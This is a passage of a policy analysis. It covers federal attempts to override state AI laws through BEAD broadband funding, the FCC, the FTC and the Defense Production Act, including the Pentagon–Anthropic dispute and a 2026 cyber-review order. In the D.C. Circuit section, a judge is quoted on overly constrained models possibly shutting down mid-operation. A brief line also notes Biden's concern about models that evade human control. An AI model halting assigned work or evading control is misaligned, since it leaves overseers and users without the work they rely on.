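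All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, pointed out that in a national market many state laws, perhaps most, influence what people do elsewhere. He added that Congress could have set a national standard for pork but had declined to, and he wondered whether the farmers had come to court because a few judges seemed easier to persuade than a majority of Congress. The administration would face the same question, since the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws.

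The farmers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which even a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost on this argument too, but the justices were much more divided. Four would have let the claim go ahead. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with them that the farmers had plausibly described a substantial burden, but she thought judges had no way to weigh money against a moral interest in how animals are treated. A developer with good evidence of nationwide costs could therefore still try this argument.

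Minnesota's law would be a poor target for this approach. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI had changed how Grok worked in the state before Frank ruled. This suggests that a company can switch off a feature in one state and keep it elsewhere. Colorado's law would have been a somewhat better target, because reducing discrimination might require retraining a model that the company sells nationwide.

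The frontier-model laws look like the best candidates for a challenge, since no developer will train a separate model for each state. But the disclosures that California and New York require cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Illinois's yearly audits would cost more, but a company challenging them would still have to persuade a court that the expense clearly outweighs the value of checking for catastrophic risks.

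## Broadband money and agency claims to override state law

The Justice Department's lawsuits depended on persuading a judge, but the December 2025 order also contained threats that federal officials could start to carry out themselves. The Commerce Department could refuse broadband money to states with AI laws it considered "onerous", and two federal commissions could claim that federal law overrode those laws. Nearly all of these steps were delayed, largely because Commerce did not finish one document.

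### The missing list

Two of the order's threats depend on Commerce's list of onerous state AI laws, which was due by 11 March 2026. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, only states with laws on the list lose broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has 90 days from the list's publication to open a proceeding on a disclosure standard. If Commerce had published the list on its due date, the FCC would have had until 9 June.

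| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce names onerous state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed, with no sign of a list since |
| Commerce issues a notice on the remaining broadband money | 11 March 2026 | A notice in early September on connecting more homes; other guidance still to come |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues a policy statement on preemption | 11 March 2026 | A proposal on 1 July, 112 days late |
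| The FCC opens a proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | The 90 days have apparently not begun |

The FCC could start before the list is published, but the order doesn't require it to. The Justice Department's task force and the FTC didn't need the list, which helps explain why they got further.

Commerce may have had political reasons to hesitate. Republican states have passed many AI laws, so an honest list would probably have included some of them. A list would also have given the states something specific to challenge in court. Without one, legislators in Virginia and Louisiana had to guess which bills might cost their states money, and some shelved bills as a precaution.

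### How much money is at stake

Congress set aside $42.5 billion for BEAD in 2021, as Bode and Masnick note on the blog Techdirt. The order's funding condition covers only the leftover "non-deployment" money. That sum is unusually large because in 2025 the administration dropped the programme's preference for fibre and made states take new bids, which let cheaper technologies such as satellite win more of the work.

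The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs BEAD, was still holding about $20 billion in June 2026. Its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance on the money would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). By September NTIA was holding $21 billion, about half the programme's money.

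NTIA then decided to use some of this money for homes and businesses that still had no service and had not been eligible in the previous year's bidding. On 4 September, the agency said that more guidance on non-deployment money was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). Money that goes to new connections is no longer non-deployment money, so the AI condition could apply to at most $21 billion, and probably to less.

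California's full allocation, for example, is about $1.86 billion, but its deployment grant is $1.42 billion, which leaves roughly $440 million that the AI condition could affect.

There is no evidence that NTIA has refused any state money over an AI law. In June, the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no indication of withholding funds. By early September, NTIA had approved the construction plans of all 56 states and territories, according to Broadband Breakfast. It approved Illinois last, but did so even though the state had enacted the strictest of the three frontier-model laws in July.

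NTIA has, however, used BEAD money against other state laws. Dayen (2026) explained in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that Governor Gavin Newsom had until 1 November to accept California's grant, on terms that would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. California took the money but disputed the terms, and it still wants to enforce two sets of rules, according to Neenan (2026) in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. Its net neutrality law stops internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, and its "carrier of last resort" rules require certain phone companies to serve anyone in their area who asks.

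An AI condition could likewise be a clause in a grant agreement with a deadline for signing. It would put more pressure on a governor than the December order has, because the governor would have to choose between keeping a specific state law and receiving a specific amount of money.

### Would the AI condition survive in court?

The leading case on grant conditions is about beer. In 1984 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5% of certain highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which sold weak beer to 19-year-olds, sued. The Supreme Court upheld the condition in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) and set out four requirements:

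- The spending must serve the general welfare.
- Congress must state the condition clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting.
- The condition must relate to the federal interest in the programme.
- The condition must not lead states to do something unconstitutional.

The Court added that financial pressure could be strong enough to amount to compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget, which the Court considered mild encouragement.

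The Court found compulsion 25 years later, in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its existing Medicaid money, which on average made up more than 10% of a state's budget. Seven justices held that this threat, which Chief Justice John Roberts called "a gun to the head", was unconstitutional.

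A state that challenged the AI condition would probably fail to show that it was being compelled to accept it. California spends more than $300 billion a year, so the $440 million it would lose is a one-time sum worth less than 0.15% of one year's budget. Rural states with small budgets have more at stake, but losing a one-time sum for new projects is still very different from losing the federal share of a health programme that millions of people already use.

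The requirement of clarity is a much bigger problem for the government. The 2021 statute doesn't mention AI, and neither did NTIA when it announced each state's allocation in 2023. States therefore joined the programme without any way of knowing that an AI law might cost them part of their money. The government could reply that states have no claim on money that exists only because of the administration's savings, but Congress appropriated that money and did not make AI policy a condition.

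The condition's link to the broadband programme is also weak. In *Dole*, the link was road safety, because young people were driving to states with a lower drinking age. The order tells NTIA to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband networks and the AI applications that rely on them. But a duty to publish a plan for catastrophic risks does not obviously make it harder to lay cable. Courts have applied the requirement of a link leniently, though, so states would be unwise to rely on it alone.

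Before considering any of these requirements, a court would have to decide whether Congress had let the executive add the condition. Trump's 2017 order on sanctuary cities failed because Congress had not given that permission. The December order cites the parts of the BEAD statute on how NTIA awards grants and what states may buy with them. The statute gives NTIA wide discretion over spending by letting it approve any other use it finds necessary for the programme's goals, but disqualifying a state because of an unrelated law is a different power. The Senate's 2025 vote against tying broadband money to state AI laws also makes it harder to argue that Congress had implicitly allowed this in 2021.

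A state would therefore have a good case but might struggle to get it heard. The BEAD statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. It also sends challenges to one federal court in Washington, which must uphold a decision unless it finds corruption, bias or misconduct. A constitutional claim might avoid those limits. However, a court would probably say there is nothing to decide until NTIA applies an AI condition.

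### The FCC's lack of authority

The FCC has already lost two important cases about preempting state law. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC tried to make states use its accounting method for telephone equipment when they set local phone rates. The Supreme Court ruled that a federal agency "literally has no power to act, let alone pre-empt" state law until Congress gives it that power.

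In the second case, the FCC repealed its own net neutrality rules in 2017 and barred states from adopting similar ones. A federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) but struck down the blanket ban on state rules. The court held that because the FCC had concluded it lacked authority to regulate broadband in this way, it also lacked authority to preempt the states. California went on to enforce its own net neutrality law, which the administration is now trying to suspend through BEAD.

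A disclosure standard for AI models would face the same objection. No statute clearly gives the FCC power over what AI developers must report about their models. Even if the commission opened its proceeding, it would need to identify a source for that power before it could displace the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The BEAD dispute suggests that the administration may have more success with grant agreements, because a state that signs one has arguably agreed not to enforce its law.

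### The FTC's theory that state laws compel deception

The federal proposal naming Colorado's law, which Sequeira reported on in July 2026, came from the FTC. The FTC (2026) approved it for public comment by two votes to none. The commissioners relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Their argument, which Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out, goes roughly like this:

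1. AI companies represent, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give users the most accurate and useful answer they can.
2. Users reasonably expect this.
3. A company that steers its model towards some other goal without telling users therefore deceives them, which section 5 prohibits.
4. Following a state law is no defence to a charge of deception.
5. If a state law requires such deception, it conflicts with section 5 and must give way.

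The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from ordinary mistakes. A company doesn't break the law when its model invents a fact because of technical limits, but it might if it misled customers about how often this happens. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the commissioners had in mind not only state laws but also companies that steer their models in response to public pressure or to promote their own policy views.

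The first four steps are a fairly ordinary use of consumer law, at least where a company has made specific promises. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) doubts that many companies have made such promises, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others warn users that answers may be wrong. It also argues that the First Amendment protects a company's choices about what its model will produce.

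The argument fails at the fifth step. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them prominently what its model is designed to do. A developer could therefore comply with both Colorado's law and section 5 by adjusting its model and telling its customers. The two laws would conflict only if the state required the adjustment and also prevented the company from adequately disclosing it. The FTC has not identified a state law that does this.

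The commissioners instead suggest that a company might reduce accuracy for the sake of equity and hide this from its customers. ICLE accepts that this could happen but replies that speculation about how a company might react doesn't make it impossible to obey both laws. The FTC's case against Colorado relies on deception that a company might commit, a gap similar to one in its earlier complaint against Rytr. The FTC had cancelled its order against Rytr about six months before, partly because the complaint never alleged that the company itself had written anything deceptive.

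The government could instead argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of section 5. In Arnold & Porter's version of this argument, the law pushes developers into changes they would find hard to disclose fully. This is a better argument than impossibility, but courts would probably still reject it, because states have regulated deceptive and unfair business alongside the FTC for decades, often under statutes modelled on section 5. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, wrote that such state laws have long been valid unless state and federal law "cannot both stand" in the same area. Its associate counsel, Jung (2026), had argued in February in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* that the FTC could override state law only where there was a direct conflict, and that courts were unlikely to find one.

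The FTC has also failed before with a much more careful attempt to override state law. In 1989, after years of hearings and evidence, it issued a formal rule that declared certain state restrictions on opticians and optometrists unfair. The next year a federal appeals court struck the rule down in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC*, because section 5 gives the FTC power over persons and companies, not over states acting as lawmakers. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. However, the FTC took the unusual step of asking for comments on this one.

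Twenty-one attorneys general, including Colorado's, urged the FTC to drop the proposal. They disputed the idea that preventing discrimination makes a model less accurate (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Their example was hiring software that automatically rejected older applicants, which led to a $365,000 settlement with a federal agency in 2023. Removing the age rule would presumably have made the software better at finding qualified people. But this is an easy case. If two groups differ in the data a model learns from, forcing it to give both the same results can make its predictions less accurate. The FTC's worry therefore has some basis, but a company can make such a change without lying about it.

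Colorado's AI law fits the FTC's argument poorly. Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that even the original law did not expressly require companies to put ideological bias into models. The state replaced that law in May, before the FTC published its proposal. The commissioners acknowledged this but argued that the new law raises similar concerns, because developers might still be liable when customers use their products to discriminate. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the replacement as a lighter framework focused on disclosure. The FTC's remedy for deception is also disclosure, so the conflict looks weaker than before.

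The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and no final version seems to have followed. Adopting it would not cancel any state law, but could help a company challenge one. It would also create a new risk for AI companies, since the FTC might investigate a model it considered ideologically slanted. The proposal would therefore tighten federal oversight of AI, though in a way that few AI safety advocates had asked for.

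### The bank regulator's 2004 rule

Agencies can preempt state law when Congress has given them the power, as an earlier fight over mortgages shows. In 1999, states began to pass laws against predatory lending, which typically means selling expensive or risky loans to borrowers who are unlikely to repay them. The laws restricted practices such as charging high fees, penalizing early repayment, and refinancing loans with no benefit to the borrower.

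The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, decided that these banks should not have to follow most of those laws. It proposed a rule on 5 August 2003, took comments, and published the final version on 13 January 2004. The rule listed the kinds of state law that national banks could ignore when making home loans, including disclosure requirements and limits on loan terms.

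The OCC had legal support for overriding state law that the FCC and FTC lack. The statute on national banks lets them make loans secured by property, subject to restrictions that the Comptroller sets by regulation or order. Federal law had also limited the states' control of national banks since the 19th century. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court held that Michigan could not make a national bank's mortgage subsidiary register with the state. The Court based its decision on the statute and did not need to rely on the OCC's regulations.

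The OCC had that clear authority and wanted to use it, so it went from a proposal to a final rule in only 161 days, even with the slower process of taking public comment. Commerce had 90 days to list state AI laws and has apparently not finished after almost a year.

The OCC also set its own lending standards to replace the state laws it displaced. It barred national banks from making loans based mainly on what the property would sell for in a foreclosure, without regard to whether the borrower could repay, and it applied section 5's ban on unfair and deceptive practices to their lending. Critics thought these standards were much weaker than the best state laws. The December order set no comparable standards for frontier models.

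### What the bank rule did to mortgages

Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White studied the rule's effects in *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012). The rule freed national banks from state lending laws but left many of their competitors bound, and it changed little in states that had no strong law. These differences created something close to an experiment, because the researchers could compare loans by both kinds of lender, before and after 2004, in states with and without strong laws.

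They found that preemption made national banks' loans riskier. In states with strong laws, the mortgages these banks made after the rule were of lower quality and more likely to default than one would expect from comparisons with other lenders and other states. The effect varied by type of loan.

In *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani measured the same rule's effect on local economies. They estimated that, in states with predatory lending laws, the rule raised annual lending by about 11% in the counties where national banks had the largest market share, relative to those where they had the smallest. House prices and employment also rose faster in the counties with the largest share, then fell sharply when the boom ended. Late mortgage payments declined during the boom and increased only in the bust.

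That delay matters when judging any decision to displace state law. A regulator checking the figures in 2005 would have seen more lending and fewer missed payments, and could reasonably have concluded that the state laws had only hindered lending.

Neither study shows that preemption caused the financial crisis. Mortgage companies outside the OCC's control made most subprime loans, the high-cost loans to borrowers with weak credit, and house prices also collapsed in places where the rule made little difference. National banks may also have changed relative to their competitors after 2004 for other reasons, such as buying riskier lenders, and comparing the two groups can't fully rule that out. The finding also comes from a market where states had already tried out their laws and researchers could count defaults. The frontier-model laws are meant to prevent rare disasters, so if a federal agency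 displaced them, years might pass without data showing whether that was a mistake.

Congress limited the OCC's power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act required the agency to consider state consumer finance laws case by case, and to have substantial evidence that a law prevents or significantly interferes with a national bank's business before overriding it. It also ended preemption for the banks' subsidiaries. These changes took effect in July 2011, more than seven years after the OCC's rule and well after the foreclosures the rule had contributed to.

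## The Defense Production Act, from safety reports to a threat against a developer's limits

The FCC and the FTC struggled to find a statute that would let them override state AI laws. The Defense Production Act raises a different problem, because Congress wrote it so broadly that lawyers disagree about where its powers end. Biden used it in 2023 to ask AI developers about the safety of their models. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drop limits on how the military could use them.

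### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. It originally had seven parts, or titles, but Congress has kept only three since 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Title I lets the president give orders to companies, Title III lets the government finance production, and Title VII contains general provisions, including one on gathering information.

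Four powers matter for AI. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains how they differ:

- The president can make a company fill a defence contract ahead of its other orders. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.
- The president can make any company that seems capable of the work accept a contract and perform it.
- The president can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as seem necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but has rarely used the power since.
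- The president can demand information from companies.

The first three powers come from Title I and the fourth from Title VII. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

All four powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and that December Congress renewed them until 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A pending bill would add five years.

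Congress probably renewed the Act again, at least briefly. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries on 8 October, and the government announced money for a gas pipeline later that month. If so, the renewal was most likely in the stopgap budget law that Trump signed on 2 September. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that this law funds the government until 11 December and extends at least one other expiring programme to the same date.

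However, the October awards are better evidence for Title III than for Title I, because they came from $1 billion that Congress had already set aside until September 2027. If the stopgap law did renew the Act, the president's power to give companies orders may run out on 11 December.

### The 2023 dispute over safety reports

Biden relied on Title VII for his reporting requirement. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called this "overreach". Critics said the country faced no AI emergency comparable to a war or a pandemic. They also said Congress had written the Act to get things produced, whereas Biden was using it to supervise products companies were already making.

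The point about an emergency is weak because Title VII doesn't require one. It covers information "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act, and Congress specified that this includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department had sent companies compulsory surveys of this kind for decades. The Act also defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

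The objection about production is more serious. A report on whether a commercial model could help someone make a biological weapon provides little information about industrial capacity. Defenders of the order could answer that the armed forces were likely to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were reliable and safe from theft. That justifies questions about security better than questions about misuse by the public, although homeland security covers some of that misuse. On the Act's wording alone, Biden probably had the better case. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

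The Trump administration has since read the Act at least as broadly. Trump declared natural gas capacity and power lines necessary for national defence, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Energy Department has set aside up to $425 million under the Act to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

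That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

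The government held that the law and elected officials should decide how the military fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold "veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

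The government had a serious democratic argument. Anthropic was refusing uses that Congress had not prohibited, and voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. But this was mainly a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so. It doesn't follow that a company must sell on whatever terms the government prefers.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

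### What the Act could have supported

Hegseth never issued an order under the Act, so it is unclear which power he would have cited. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth meant Title I, and distinguishes two demands he might have made under it.

The milder demand was for the existing model without the contractual limits. The government could have argued that only the terms of sale would change, not the product. The allocation power, which lets the president set conditions, seems to allow this. The power to put defence contracts first is a less certain basis for it, because the regulations let a company refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

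Anthropic could have replied that the limits were part of the service and that it did not offer anyone a version of Claude without them. Charlie Bullock, whose work on the Act featured in the 2024 case for executive action, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein finds that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

Lin later found that the limits in the Pentagon's usage policy were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model. This helped the company show that it was not a threat to military systems, but it also makes it hard to describe Claude without those terms as a different product.

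The more extreme demand was for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the company's safety limits from the model itself. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly let the president order one. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court whose work Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power explicitly. Some agencies have taken the broader view that they can require companies to supply products the companies don't ordinarily make, but the regulations normally let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply.

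The government's best reply would have been that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. Even so, a court might have applied the major questions doctrine and required clearer authorization from Congress.

Courts have been reluctant to force a company to work against its own product. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help investigators get into a locked iPhone. The government had relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that fills gaps in court procedure. The government would have had a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly lets the president compel companies.

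Forced retraining would also have raised a free speech question. FIRE (2026), a free speech organisation, and several other groups argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some choices made through algorithms are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this protection extends.

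In practice the two demands might have been hard to separate. A Claude model doesn't change after the Pentagon installs it, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. An order for only the existing model would have left the military with ageing software. An order that also covered later models would have involved the government in how Anthropic trained them.

### Exclusion instead of compulsion

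On 26 February Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was having the company declared a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day.

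The Pentagon had gone from threatening to compel Anthropic's services to banning them, although both men required the company to keep supplying the military for up to six months. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two statutes. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts disagreed.

| | Designation under section 3252 | Designation under the 2018 Supply Chain Security Act |
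|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Risk the statute covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product |
| Early ruling | 26 March: the court blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Judge Lin set the designation aside | 25 September: the court upheld the designation, 2–1 |
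| Finding on free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin also ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers but found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Michael had prepared the official risk assessment one business day after Hegseth announced its result. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

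The threat to use the Defense Production Act also hurt the government's case. Lin pointed out that invoking the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, days before Hegseth called the company a danger to it. A government can need a product and still distrust its maker, but Lin also found no evidence that anyone at the Pentagon had identified a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before the dispute.

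The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law as covering what a supplier does to its product, regardless of the supplier's motives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Judge Gregory Katsas described a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That worry would apply to other companies' models too. In Lin's court, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

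The two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin's explanation fits the broad measures well, because a buyer worried about its own systems has no need to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion from military systems, because the Pentagon had been asking for the same contract term for months and Hegseth wanted it in every AI contract.

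Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's likely replacement would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated too. If she is right, the Pentagon can put similar pressure on AI companies without using the Defense Production Act or having to show that Title I covers its demands.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published that day, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. Other parts of the government have worked with Anthropic on using Mythos, a newer model, for cybersecurity.

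### From information to compulsion

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Hegseth's threat, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Gathering information, under Title VII | Probably compelled contracts or allocation, under Title I |
| Aim | To learn how developers tested and protected their models | To remove one developer's limits on military use |
| Companies affected | Any developer above a computing threshold | Anthropic |
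| Speed | A compulsory survey after 88 days | A deadline of three days |
| Outcome | Trump revoked the order before regular reporting began | The Pentagon excluded the company instead |

The Pentagon's demand was an unusual way to loosen limits on AI, because Anthropic had set the two restrictions itself and no law required them. Removing them would have given the military more freedom to use Claude, but it would also have given the government more control over Anthropic.

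Biden's order may have made the later threat slightly more credible. Rozenshtein notes that after 2023 Anthropic would have found it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. The effect was probably small, because Title I already covers services in general terms, and a power to ask questions doesn't imply a power to order a product. The larger problem is that Congress gave the president both powers and hasn't set rules for military AI. Rozenshtein argues that if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been much more comfortable selling to the military, and there would have been no threat.

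## The 2026 orders that moved back towards oversight

On 2 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He had revoked Biden's AI order 498 days earlier. In the new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump still took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years, but he also wrote that advanced AI raised new national security problems, which agencies had to handle together. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

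### Why Trump changed course

Concern about hacking prompted the order, and officials were particularly worried about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned in a summary of the order that AI models can find unknown software flaws by themselves, write code to exploit them and carry out complex operations with little human help.

Defenders can use the same abilities to fix flaws before attackers find them, and much of the order is meant to get good tools to defenders quickly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 30 days to issue directives protecting civilian government systems. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would share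 the work of finding flaws and distributing patches.

This focus made the order much narrower than Biden's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. Biden's definition included models that could help make biological weapons or evade human control. Only cyber capability counts under Trump's order, so a model that was highly capable in biology but poor at hacking would fall outside the review.

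### How the review works

Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a procedure with these steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides after consulting other officials.
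4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Developers don't have to take part. The order adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

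Trump gave up little by refusing to license models. Mark and Scher had concluded that existing law could not support a full licensing system, as had Bullock and colleagues, so he was probably disclaiming a power he didn't have. The refusal also applies only to section 3. Congress could still create a licence, and a later president could drop the clause.

Testing what a model can do is a better approach than Biden's threshold of computing operations, which Omaar had criticised as only a rough guide to capability. The drawback is that the test is classified, so a company can't run it itself, whereas it could work out whether it had passed 10²⁶ operations. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* points out that a company might otherwise underestimate its own model and release it, which explains why developers can ask in advance.

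Biden's order required companies to report on their models, including the results of red-team tests. Trump's order goes further by seeking access to the models themselves, but makes that access voluntary. The order's phrase "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer that offered a single day would still comply. The order also does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. Officials could ask the developer to wait or to start with fewer partners, but section 3 gives them no power to stop a release.

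### The draft that Trump withdrew

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting leading AI executives. Trump signed the order 12 days after the planned date, so some early reports are wrong to date it 21 May.

Press reports linked the postponement to calls from David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and other industry figures. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis for the legal publication Lawfare "AI Governance by Phone Call".

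Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to it. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences, both in section 3. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The signed order allows 30.

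Sources agree that the access period was shortened from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed order, but they disagree on which release ends it. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* describes access for up to 90 days before public release, shortened to 30, and reports that industry representatives thought the longer period would slow down their products. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also refers to access before publication. But in the signed text, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it. BGR describes both versions this way and is probably right about the draft too, since EDUCAUSE misses the distinction even in the signed order.

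The order gives the government access first and trusted partners access afterwards. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) instead describes some operators of critical infrastructure as sharing the government's 30 days of access.

The other change added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom agencies must consult. Commerce acts here through NIST, which houses the testing centre that began as Biden's AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic already provided for access to major new models before and after release. Commerce gained a say in designing the procedure but apparently not in individual decisions, since the order does not name it among the officials for the NSA director to consult before designating a model.

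The shorter access period is consistent with the reported calls but doesn't prove that they caused it. The White House might have accepted companies' objections to 90 days without the calls. The public had no comparable chance to object, though it normally would have had one in a rulemaking.

### What happened after the signing

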